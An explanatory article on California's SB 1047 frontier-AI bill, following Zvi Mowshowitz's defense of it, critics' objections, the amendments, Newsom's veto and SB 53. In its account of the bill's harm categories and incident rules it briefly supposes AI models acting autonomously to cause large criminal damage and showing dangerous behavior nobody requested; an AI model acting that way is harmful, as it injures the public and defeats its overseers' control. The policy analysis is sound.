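# Zvi Mowshowitz's Defense of California's SB 1047, May 2024

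## The bill, its defender and the dispute of spring 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, 2024. Developers would have had to protect these models from theft, test whether they could help someone cause mass casualties or damage on a similar scale, and take precautions before release. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

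Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, became one of the bill's leading public defenders. His main text on it, a long post of May 2, 2024, responds to about thirty questions and objections. He also wrote a close reading of the bill in February, a condensed defense for the magazine *Asterisk* in May, and a post on the June amendments.

Wiener gave two main reasons for the bill. He wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that many companies already tested their largest models for dangerous abilities, but that growing competition would tempt them to cut corners. Congress had also not acted, though he said he would be glad to see a federal law override his own. A state law could still reach most of the industry, because most companies that build such models have their headquarters in California.

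The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a 38-page analysis for a hearing on April 2, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Some technology companies and labor organizations supported the bill at that stage. A coalition of industry associations and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it.

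### What the bill asked of a developer

The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set out a developer's duties roughly in the order they would arise. The developer first had to determine whether the planned model was a covered model, meaning one large or capable enough for the duties to apply. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or arithmetic steps. It also qualified if it used enough computing power that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common tests as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Mowshowitz, in the Asterisk article *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, put the cost of that much computing at between tens and hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer of a smaller and weaker model had no duties and did not have to file any forms.

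The bill placed no duties on people who made derivative models, which included copies of an existing model, modified versions, and combinations of a model with other software. If a company downloaded a model from Meta and adapted it, Meta would have remained responsible. The definition did not limit how much extra training a derivative could receive, and Mowshowitz came to regard this as one of the bill's two serious flaws.

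A developer of a new covered model could then look for a limited duty exemption, which lifted most of the remaining duties. The test was whether the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, after allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. A hazardous capability was the capacity to enable any of four kinds of harm:

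- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage;
- conduct by a model acting on its own that would be criminal in a human and does at least $500 million of damage;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The harm also had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model.

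A developer could claim the exemption before training began if it expected the new model to score lower on all the relevant tests than a model already known to be harmless or already exempt, and to have no greater general capability. The Asterisk article describes developers as applying for the exemption, which makes the process sound more like licensing than it was. Under the bill's text, the developer made the determination itself and certified it under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. A developer that made an honest mistake stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it had met the ordinary duties.

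Before training a model, a developer without an exemption had to guard the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) against skilled and well-funded attackers. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down on every machine in its control, and to follow "covered guidance", meaning relevant guidance from the Division and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, plus the industry's best practices.

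Above all, it had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the model would lack hazardous capabilities or that safeguards would prevent critical harms (the bill's name for the harms listed above). "Reasonable assurance" is an auditing term for high confidence short of certainty. The protocol also had to specify the tests, the results that would count as passing, and what would trigger a shutdown. It had to explain how the tests allowed for fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, and describe them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

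Mowshowitz stressed in Asterisk that developers would write these plans and that the government would not dictate them. He was right that developers would write them, but the Division could add criteria for the protocol through guidance that developers had to follow, so the state would have had more influence over the content than the Asterisk article suggests. In the longer post he granted that the objection to open-ended guidance was fair, though he thought any workable regime would need some way to update its rules.

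Beyond requiring paperwork and testing, the bill barred a developer from training a model if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Scott Alexander otherwise endorsed Mowshowitz's reading in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, but he found this the least sensible of the rules because a developer can hardly know what a model will be able to do before training it. He asked for the clause to be clarified.

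Once training ended, the developer ran the tests in its protocol. If the results were good, it had a second chance to claim the exemption, with a certification that set out the methods and results. A developer that did not claim the exemption could still release the model if it had put reasonable safeguards in place. These had to stop people from using the model, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm. They also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the model's actions could be traced to that model. If an unreasonable risk remained despite these safeguards, the developer could not release the model.

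After a model's release, the developer's chief technology officer or a more senior executive had to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Mowshowitz's short version describes this certification as a report confirming that the developer is reviewing its protocols, but the bill also required an account of the model's hazardous capabilities, the test results, and an assessment of the risk that the protocol might fail.

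The bill also gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Incidents included the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, unauthorized use of a hazardous capability, and dangerous behavior that no user had requested. An exemption removed the annual certification but only part of the duty to report incidents, since developers of exempt models would still have had to report dangerous behavior that no user had requested.

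The Division would issue guidance, receive these filings and publish anonymized incident reports. It could not block a release, and only the state's Attorney General could sue. Other parts of the bill drew less argument. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. This rule covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, fast enough in theory to reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but did not fund it.

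### From the first reading to the objections of April

In mid-February, Mowshowitz went through the original text section by section in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. He judged it a good-faith effort that would do some good, and his reservations came mostly from wanting more safety. He disliked California acting as though it were the federal government, even in a good cause. He thought the state could probably bind the biggest companies for now, but not once the stakes rose. The rules might then end up in state law, where a company with enough to gain could ignore them, while Congress never passed anything. He thought the fines were limited, worried that the bill did not have "enough teeth", and wrote that anyone who wanted to ignore the law probably could.

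He was also uneasy about exemptions based on test scores. A developer could deliberately hold a score down, an earlier developer could have inflated the score used for comparison, and the tests might measure the wrong things. He was surprised, too, that a developer could release a model after failing to establish that it was safe.

The same post contains his first exchange with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Ball had written that the bill applied the precautionary principle to all AI development and would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Mowshowitz answered that no existing model with open weights, meaning published parameters that anyone can run and modify, came near the threshold. Mowshowitz saw what Ball called a precautionary principle as an escape clause, because developers that could show safety in advance skipped most of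 the duties and the rest were still free to train and test.

Mowshowitz had the better argument on the claim about all AI development, since the bill did not apply to most developers. He went too far on training, because the March 20 version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee summarized, did forbid training where an unreasonable risk remained. That rule was precautionary, though it covered only a small class of models.

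Earlier versions of the bill required developers to determine, before training, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". The April 16 amendments renamed this the limited duty exemption and said that developers "may" seek it. Mowshowitz thought the new wording was clearer and the substance mostly the same. He could also now answer critics who believed that nobody could train a model without the exemption by pointing out that it was optional.

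The bill had attracted little attention until late April. Then a claim spread that the legislature had "fast tracked" it, and many people objected to the bill on Twitter and Substack. Mowshowitz called the claim disputed and seemingly incorrect, and Wiener later denied it outright. The bill's schedule supports them. Another committee voted on it on April 23, after the Judiciary hearing, and LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) shows that it went onto the Senate's suspense file on May 6, with an Appropriations hearing set for May 16.

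### The question-and-answer post

Mowshowitz responded by collecting every objection he could find, including replies to a request he posted on Twitter, and rereading the bill with them in mind. He sorted them into objections that pointed to real defects, objections that misread the text or misunderstood how law works in practice, and alarmist rhetoric with little connection to the bill.

The long post also describes a group of critics that the Asterisk version leaves out. They wanted developers to be free to publish the weights of very capable future models, saw that ordinary safety requirements would get in the way, and so seemed to want no requirements. This disagreement is about policy, so a closer reading of the bill would not settle it.

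Mowshowitz drafted changes to fix the defects he acknowledged in the bill. Of the two important ones, one would have made whoever heavily retrained a model responsible for it, and the other would have changed the comparison baseline, meaning the tools a wrongdoer is assumed to have without the model in question. Smaller proposals included indexing the $500 million figure to inflation and waiving fees for small businesses. Critics deserve part of the credit, since Quintin Pope and Jon Askonas had both pointed out the problem with derivative models. Mowshowitz also asked opponents what they would do instead, and complained that most offered nothing.

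Much of Mowshowitz's case depends on how he expected officials and courts to behave. Many critics read the bill as if a hostile state would enforce every clause to its limit. He thought this reading was useful for finding loopholes but a poor forecast, because prosecutors use discretion and judges reject absurd results. Jessica Taylor, one of the critics he answered, read the requirements literally and concluded that it would be better to drop the bill or openly ban the training of covered models. He found her ideal of strict, literal law appealing but said it did not describe the American legal system. A reader who trusts regulators less than he did could accept his account of the text and still fear the bill.

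The condensed version in Asterisk brought the argument to a wider audience, and Alexander's post brought it to a still wider one. Alexander began as a skeptic of California legislation but came to think SB 1047 was "a pretty good bill". His summary listed three kinds of harm but left out the catch-all for threats of comparable severity, which had worried several critics. He also worried that courts might gradually stretch a sensible law into something its drafters never intended.

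### Amendment, passage and veto

Wiener published his open letter on May 20. He wrote that he had turned down proposals for state licensing, automatic liability and lawsuits by members of the public, and was considering changes to the definitions of covered and derivative models. The Senate passed the bill the next day, 32 to 1.

The June 5 amendments narrowed coverage to models whose training cost more than $100 million and addressed both defects Mowshowitz had stressed. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz welcomed the fixes but deplored the narrower coverage, which he blamed on industry lobbying and false claims. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Dean Ball conceded that the bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with foreseeable harms if such harms were in prospect. He did not believe they were, and argued that policy should respond to known facts, not guesses, including Mowshowitz's.

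Further amendments followed later that month. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis dated June 18, proposed to remove the limited duty exemption and to require outside audits from 2028. Much of the May post therefore explains a mechanism that was dropped by the end of the summer. The argument outside the legislature still grew harsher. By July, Fortune (2024) was reporting a public exchange of letters between Wiener and two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, the venture capital firm a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator. Wiener told the magazine he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

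Wiener amended the bill again in August, narrowing the penalties among other changes. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presented the amendments as a response to industry, academic and open-source concerns. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate gave final approval on August 29; the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the tallies as 48–16 and 30–9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a later bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

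## Which models and companies the bill would have covered

Mowshowitz answered many objections to SB 1047 by pointing out that the bill would not apply to the people who raised them. That answer depends on the bill's definition of a covered model, which included any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model expected to perform about as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation.

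President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set its threshold at the same number of operations but had no such clause. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, thought the clause important because training methods keep improving, which lets developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. A rule that only counted operations would eventually fail to cover models as powerful as those it originally covered.

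*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates training operations using a common rule of thumb, which multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it trains on, and then by six. By that formula, a model with 405 billion parameters would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

### How many models qualified

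In February, Mowshowitz thought at most three existing models might qualify: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude, though he was not sure about Claude. By May he thought the definition probably covered no available model, open or closed.

A change in the bill's wording explains most of the difference. The original text covered models that performed similarly on the tests used for state-of-the-art models, which Mowshowitz took to mean any model as good as the best then available. The later text compared a model with what 10^26 operations could produce in 2024, a higher threshold that he placed somewhere between GPT-4 and its expected successor, GPT-5. He thought the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta was still training, might reach it, and presumed that Llama 4 would.

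Published figures support his May count. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) lists GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. Meta reported 3.5 × 10^25 for the finished Llama 3 405B, about a third of the threshold, and *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on backing up models during training, calculated almost the same number from the model's design. The similar-performance clause probably would not have covered Llama 3 405B either, because a developer using 2024 methods would expect it to do worse than a model trained at the threshold.

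The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in June that the most advanced models had been trained with roughly a tenth of the bill's threshold for computing power. This estimate was too low for GPT-4, but the committee was right that the bill targeted models that did not yet exist. The bill would have applied first to the next models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and perhaps Meta.

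### Startups and cheaper computing

Critics worried more about later years. Dean Ball argued in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that as computing power became easier to get and training methods improved, open models as good as GPT-4 would become common, as GPT-3.5-level models already had. Startups would then come under rules written for the largest companies.

Ball also objected to Mowshowitz's statement that the companies with reason to worry were "Mistral and Meta, not small start-ups". He replied that Mistral was a French startup less than a year old, almost certainly with fewer than 50 employees, while Meta had more than 60,000. He hoped that many such startups would compete at the frontier, as OpenAI had come to do within a few years. Ball was right that Mistral was a startup, but it raised 600 million euros in June 2024 and could also afford to write a safety plan.

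Anjney Midha, a general partner at the venture capital firm a16z, made a similar case in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). He said algorithms were becoming more efficient and computing cheaper, so models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations would soon match a 2024 model trained with 10^26. He concluded that the threshold would "quickly expand" to cover many more models and would burden small developers.

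Midha combined two trends that have opposite effects on how many companies the bill would cover. Cheaper computing lets more companies afford 10^26 operations. But more efficient algorithms let developers get the same result with fewer operations, so more of them stay below that fixed threshold. Efficiency could bring startups under the bill only through the similar-performance clause, which Senator Wiener had removed two weeks before Midha's interview appeared.

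The objection was sound, however, against the bill as it stood in May, and Mowshowitz partly accepted it. He wrote that by 2027 smaller models might match GPT-5, and that the bill would then apply to many more companies. He did not think this would make the bill too broad. If nobody could show that models of that ability were safe without precautions, he saw no reason to exempt a developer because its model was cheap to train.

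Smaller developers were still far from 10^26 operations in early 2026. *UberWeb* gives training estimates for 15 open models, ranging from 1.8 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 operations, so the largest run used 1.7 percent of the threshold. Most of the models are deliberately small, but Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, uses 13 billion of them for each token, and took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations to train. These figures cover only computing, so they don't show how many such models would have met the similar-performance test.

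### Whether the exemption protected developers behind the frontier

Mowshowitz's other answer to the startup objection was the limited duty exemption. A company could claim it by pointing to a stronger model that was already exempt, so the costs of testing would fall mainly on whoever was building the most capable model.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who broadly supported the bill, read it the same way in *Thoughts on SB 1047* (2024). He expected perhaps three organizations to need the full precautions at any time, and the others to claim exemptions by comparison with other models. He also thought the first models above 10^26 operations would probably be harmless, so exemptions would be common.

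Greenblatt also found weak points in the exemption. The comparison had to hold on "all benchmarks" that counted, but the bill did not list them. Test scores are noisy, and a model that is weaker overall can still score higher on one test, so a developer that plainly deserved the exemption could be denied it under a literal reading. He also asked what would happen if one company relied on another's exemption and a court later struck that exemption down, possibly after the company relying on it had trained and released its model.

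The exemption also protected only developers that were behind the best model known to be harmless. If the leading company's newest model could help someone make a biological weapon, that model would not be exempt, and a startup planning a somewhat weaker model could not use it to claim an exemption. The startup would have to compare its model with an older, harmless one, and if it expected its own to be better, it would have to meet all of the bill's requirements. Greenblatt acknowledged that every developer at that level would then need safety protocols. Startups would therefore lose the exemption just as the risks became real. Mowshowitz intended that result, but it makes his reassurance to startups weaker than it sounds.

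The exemption did not last. The California Chamber of Commerce said developers faced a "catch-22", in that they had to establish a model's safety before training it but could not test it until afterward. This misread the bill, since the exemption was optional and developers could claim it after training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless quoted the complaint with approval when it proposed in June to abolish the exemption. It added that if large models were inherently risky, it made little sense to excuse some of them entirely.

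In a comment on July 23, Greenblatt wrote that the removal probably made compliance notably more expensive without improving safety. He expected costs to rise substantially for some companies behind the frontier, which could no longer claim an exemption before they started training. He still thought the bill was probably good, but he was less certain than before. By midsummer, then, one of the main points in Mowshowitz's answer to the startups no longer held. But by that time the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing, so the companies that lost the exemption were not small.

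### Incumbents, researchers and companies that might leave

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, thought the similar-performance clause was meant to protect the largest companies, because a competitor that matched their models with less computing would face the same compliance costs and lose part of its advantage.

Mowshowitz replied that the clause existed because safety depended on a model's ability, and the number of operations was only the best available estimate of that ability. He conceded that regulation can protect incumbents and that this bill might do so to some degree, but he expected compliance to cost little compared with training. When one opponent later put the cost at $500,000 to $2 million, Mowshowitz called the figure absurd and noted that it would still be at most 2 percent of a $100 million training run.

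Mowshowitz would have agreed that the clause was too broad if a high score on a single test could trigger it, but the bill referred to general performance. Some critics read the clause as setting the bar at the weakest model that anyone trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so that one badly made giant model would bring many ordinary models under the bill. Mowshowitz thought the comparison was obviously with what a competent developer could achieve, and he proposed that the bill say so.

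Greenblatt shared some of Chilson's dislike of the clause, but for different reasons. In *Thoughts on SB 1047* he recommended keeping only the threshold of 10^26 operations, because it was simpler, would frighten developers less, and did not depend on tests that companies could game. He also noted that the price of computing falls more slowly and predictably than training methods improve, so the threshold alone would keep the bill confined to expensive models for longer. He accepted the risk that models trained with 10^25 operations could one day become dangerous.

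Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, warned that the bill would raise barriers to entry and that its fees would burden small businesses. The bill let the Frontier Model Division charge developers fees to cover its costs. Mowshowitz was willing to waive the fees for small companies, and said that a barrier could only affect companies training covered models. He also suggested that newcomers would benefit from copying larger developers' safety protocols. This was optimistic in May, when the bill required developers to send their protocols to the state but not to publish them. According to Ball's *SB 1047 is Amended*, the August amendments required developers to publish the protocols with redactions.

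Martin Casado, another general partner at a16z, called the bill a disaster and an attack on innovation, and warned that it would harm research. Mowshowitz answered that researchers had no duties under the bill unless they trained a covered model, which no university was close to affording. Professors would therefore not have had to file safety plans with the state.

Researchers could still lose something if large companies stopped publishing their weights, because academics and startups build on models such as Llama. Ball argued in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that the freedom to modify a model is of little use if nobody can lawfully release one worth modifying. Mowshowitz granted that the bill might eventually limit how capable an open model could be, at some unknown level above GPT-4, but he considered that acceptable for the sake of safety. Several well-known academics disagreed. *The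 Endgame of California's Anti-AI*, an article by an opponent of the bill, lists the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Ion Stoica and Andrew Ng among its opponents.

Midha also predicted that most startups would have to move to friendlier states or countries. Mowshowitz doubted that moving would help, because he presumed the bill was not meant to let companies avoid it by leaving. Even if moving did help, he thought the few companies the bill covered would not care enough to go, since they already put up with California's taxes. He acknowledged that a few might leave years later if they wanted to release powerful models and could not meet the requirements.

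The final bill supports his first point. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it applied to any company doing business in the state whose models met the other conditions. The bill would still have covered a developer that moved its offices to Texas, unless the developer also gave up its Californian customers. The veto left Midha's prediction untested, and SB 53 would be a poor test of it because its duties are lighter.

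### The June revision

On June 5, Wiener replaced the similar-performance clause with a $100 million minimum for the cost of computing. A model now had to meet that minimum as well as exceed 10^26 operations in training. The developer would reasonably estimate the cost using average cloud prices at the time of training. From 2026, the state would raise the dollar figure each year with inflation.

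The effect depends on what 10^26 operations cost. Mowshowitz cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of about $70 million, or $110 million on an older type of chip. At $110 million, any model that passed the first test would also pass the second, so the threshold would stay at 10^26 operations. At $70 million, a developer could use 1.43 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million, so that would be the real threshold. The table repeats the calculation for lower prices, without adjusting for inflation.

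| Price of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Threshold in practice |
|---|---|---|
| $110 million | 0.91 × 10^26 | 1.00 × 10^26 |
| $70 million | 1.43 × 10^26 | 1.43 × 10^26 |
| $35 million | 2.86 × 10^26 | 2.86 × 10^26 |
| $17.5 million | 5.71 × 10^26 | 5.71 × 10^26 |

Better training methods widen the gap between the old definition and the new one. Suppose the price of 10^26 operations falls to $35 million and developers learn to get the same performance from half as many operations. Under the May definition, a model trained with just over 5 × 10^25 operations could qualify, because it would match a 10^26 model from 2024. Under the June definition, a model would need 2.86 × 10^26 operations, nearly six times as many. This is why Mowshowitz said a law that had been getting stronger over time would now get weaker.

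Mowshowitz hoped the change would matter little in practice, because the leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model, and anyone spending less would probably be far enough behind to qualify for an exemption anyway. That reasoning holds only while the leading models are harmless. If they were dangerous, a cheaper model just behind them might be dangerous too, and under the new definition its developer would have no duties.

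Amendments from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold number of operations starting in 2027, but not the $100 million minimum. The committee acknowledged that the legislature might have to lower that minimum if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

The revision won over few of the bill's prominent critics. Midha said it had the same basic flaws because it still regulated models instead of their misuse. He also asked whether the $100 million included data, researchers' salaries and earlier training runs. The amendment had already partly answered this by counting only the computing used to train the model. Ball had a better practical objection, which was that the bill gave developers no way to find out the official market price. Those near the threshold therefore could not be sure whether their models were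 covered. Mowshowitz agreed that this needed fixing and suggested that the Division publish a price. In August, Ball wrote in *SB 1047 is Amended* that his main criticisms had hardly changed. A higher threshold would not resolve them, since they concerned the powers of the new regulator, the lack of established safety standards and the future of open models.

Mowshowitz kept supporting the bill despite its narrower coverage. In *Guide to SB 1047*, his reading of the August version, he called it by far the best light-touch bill anyone was going to get.

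### Newsom's objection and the rule in SB 53

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

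The clause that Wiener removed in June would have met part of this objection, because it covered smaller models that performed as well as large ones. But a specialized model, such as one trained only to design proteins, might be dangerous and still do badly on tests of general ability, so neither version of the definition would have covered it. Newsom's criticism that the bill overlooked small models was also hard to reconcile with the startups' fear that it would cover too many small developers.

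In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz singled out the passage about smaller models for criticism. He thought the real choice was between making sure powerful systems were safe when companies built them and restricting how people used them afterwards. He considered the second approach unworkable because nobody could enforce the restrictions on users, let alone on the systems themselves.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models, according to *SB 53* (2025), the same Assembly committee's analysis of Wiener's next bill. The law Newsom signed in September 2025 still uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, though it also counts the computing a developer uses for later fine-tuning. It has no similar-performance clause or minimum training cost, but its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.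 The revenue threshold protects startups more directly than SB 1047 did, but the definition still excludes small, dangerous models, a gap Newsom had complained about.

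## Which harms counted, and who answered for a modified model

The bill placed its most demanding duties on developers whose models might have a hazardous capability, a term that covered four categories of harm. Mowshowitz presumed everyone would agree that the first, weapons that cause mass casualties, should count. Critics focused on the $500 million damage threshold in the second and third (cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by a model acting on its own) and on the loose wording of the fourth, other threats of comparable severity.

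### Pope's cybercrime calculation

Quintin Pope feared that ordinary crime would add up to $500 million. He cited an FBI report that put the damage from cybercrime in 2023 at about $12.5 billion, and supposed that 5 percent of criminals would use whichever open model was the most capable at the time:

0.05 × $12.5 billion = $625 million

Any open model better than the existing ones would then predictably play a part in more than $500 million of damage, so Pope concluded that the bill would ban it, even if the criminals would have done just as much harm without it. By his figures, a model would pass the $500 million threshold once it had a 4 percent share of cybercrime. He added that $500 million is very little for an economy, so any model that benefited many people would eventually have side effects that large.

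Mowshowitz replied that most of this damage would not count. Pope's total included cybercrime of every kind, but the second category covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, and the third covered only crimes a model committed autonomously. Fraud by a person who used a model to write phishing emails fell into neither category.

Mowshowitz argued that "comparable severity" in the fourth category could not simply mean $500 million of damage, because the second and third categories would then be redundant. He thought the phrase referred to something acute, such as a very large riot. Diffuse harms like medical errors or malware emails might also qualify, but only if they caused billions of dollars in losses that would not otherwise have happened.

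The post also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter replied that the bill did not define "severity" and that a court could plausibly take it to mean cost. Another reader found Mowshowitz's argument fairly persuasive but wanted a lawyer's opinion. According to a further reply, a court could apply the general fourth category both to worse harms that cost less and to milder harms that cost more. The specific categories would still have a purpose, but almost anything could fall under the fourth.

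Mowshowitz's reading is more natural, since the drafters would have had no reason to mention critical infrastructure if any $500 million loss counted. But he conceded that diffuse harm could count if the total were high enough, so part of Pope's objection still holds. A model used in a fifth of all cybercrime would be linked to $2.5 billion of damage a year, and its developer would have to argue that the criminals could have committed the crimes without it.

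Mowshowitz proposed that the bill say the damage had to be acute and concentrated. The California Legislature's June 5 text did not include that requirement, although it changed "other threats" to "other grave threats" and indexed the $500 million to inflation, as he had asked. By August, according to Mowshowitz's guide to the final version, a cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. Ryan Greenblatt, another supporter, still thought the bar for massive harm was somewhat too low, as he wrote in *Thoughts on SB 1047*.

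The June text also limited the third category to conduct that resulted in injury, theft or property damage and that would be a crime if a human did it "with the necessary mental state". Mowshowitz considered the reference to mental state a technical fix. One of his readers worried that it would widen the bill, because even answering a factual question can be a crime if the person means to help a criminal. The August text reduced this risk by requiring that the model act with limited human oversight.

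John Pressman, another critic, objected to any fixed limit on harm. He argued that criminals also benefit from a general technology, so a fixed limit mostly restricts how much the technology can be used. He suggested weighing the extra benefit of a release against the extra harm, as he understood the Federal Trade Commission to do with products. Mowshowitz liked the idea of a cost-benefit test but wanted developers to complete it before starting a project, because a regulator that stepped in afterward could not take back weights that people had already downloaded.

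### The comparison baseline

A harm counted only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". This condition contradicted a claim, which Mowshowitz attributed to two prominent venture capitalists, that open-source developers could be liable when a model gave out information anyone could find through Google.

The bill compared having a model with having no covered model at all, and Mowshowitz explained why with two imaginary companies, Acme and Zenith. Each releases a model that can help with attacks on critical infrastructure, and criminals use both. If the law compared each model with the next best alternative, Acme could say that the criminals would have used Zenith's model, Zenith could say the same about Acme's, and neither would be responsible.

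But under the comparison, harmless models could also be blamed. Once businesses use covered models for everyday work, almost any project, including a criminal one, becomes harder without them. In Mowshowitz's example, a model manages payroll taxes well enough to free up money to hire someone, who then builds a nuclear bomb. He did not expect a court to blame the model, but he wanted the bill to rule that out.

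Mowshowitz's proposed amendment would have assumed that the wrongdoer already had access to other covered models known to be safe. A criminal who used Zenith's model to schedule meetings could have used a safe model instead, so the scheduling would not count against Zenith. If Acme's and Zenith's models helped equally with an attack, either both would have a hazardous capability or neither would.

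The June 5 text adopted nearly the same rule. It compared the harm with what someone could do if the only covered models they had were those that qualified for a limited duty exemption. Mowshowitz credited Charles Foster with pointing out this effect and wrote that it resolved one of his two main concerns.

The new baseline had a weakness because it would move as developers released better models. Suppose each new model cuts the effort needed for an attack by 10 percent compared with the last exempt model, and a cut that small doesn't count as significant. Each model could then qualify for an exemption and become part of the baseline for the next. After ten such models, the attack would take only 35 percent of the original effort. The exemption's required safety margin would have slowed this drift but might not have stopped it.

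The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found a different fault two weeks later. If an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, its developer could argue that the harm was no harder to cause without AI, since anyone can pick up a knife. The committee proposed dropping the comparison and excluding only harms that came from publicly accessible information. It admitted that this exclusion did not address information that another advanced AI had put online. The August text fixed this by requiring that an ordinary person could reasonably find the information from sources other than covered models.

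### Models that other people changed

The bill made the original developer responsible for derivative models, and the May version did not limit how much a later developer could add. In Mowshowitz's example of the problem, a company called Acme trains Meta's largest Llama 3 model with another 10^27 operations and produces Acme-5, which performs at the level expected of GPT-5. Acme would have done most of the training, but Acme-5 would still count as a derivative of Llama.

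Mowshowitz wrote that Acme, not Meta, should have to answer for such a model. Acme would have used more than 25 times as much computing as Meta did on the finished Llama 3 405B, which was itself below the threshold for coverage. Read literally, the bill would therefore have imposed no duties on either company, and one of the most capable models in the world would not have been covered.

Pope pointed out that the same thing could happen to any open model, however harmless. Another critic, who posts as xlr8harder, argued that a developer might not even be able to release untrained weights, which are the starting point for training. Dean Ball had already found the definition ambiguous in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. It excluded "entirely independently trained" models, and Ball was unsure whether this exclusion could cover a model fine-tuned without the original developer's involvement.

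Nick Moran compared the rule to a ban on selling blank books because of what a buyer might write in them. In his example, a developer teaches a model nothing about chemistry or weapons, and someone else fine-tunes it on chemical weapons manuals. Mowshowitz replied that the cost of the change mattered. Most of the work in making a book is writing it, so the seller of blank paper contributes little. But if a small, cheap round of training makes a model dangerous, he argued, the original developer has done most of the work and should be responsible. He accepted Moran's comparison when the later training cost about as much as the original. He also thought it mattered whether the fine-tuned model helped the user much more than the manuals alone would have.

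Mowshowitz proposed that responsibility should pass to the later developer once that developer used 25 percent of the original model's training compute or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. The June 5 text included the 25 percent rule but not the 10^26 limit. The omission mattered only for models originally trained with more than 4 × 10^26 operations, because below that level the 25 percent limit was already the lower one. Developers who let others fine-tune their models also had to give those others enough information to tell whether they had reached the limit.

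The Assembly committee then proposed a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. The table shows how much further training each rule allowed before responsibility passed to whoever did that training.

| Rule | Original model trained with 10^26 operations | Original model trained with 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| May text | No limit | No limit |
| Mowshowitz's proposal | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^26 |
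| June 5 text | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Committee's proposal | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |

The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe after that much further training. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples are enough to start changing a model's behavior. The committee estimated that those examples amount to roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the original training data. It still kept the limit, and proposed letting the Frontier Model Division revise it from 2027.

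The committee also found a loophole that Mowshowitz had missed. The definition of a derivative model did not require the model to belong to someone else, so a developer could copy its own model onto different hardware and claim the copy was exempt. The committee closed the loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

The August version kept the fixed limit and added a minimum of $10 million in computing costs. According to Mowshowitz, a single developer had to do all the fine-tuning that counted toward the limit, so the original developer would remain responsible if several companies each made smaller changes in turn.

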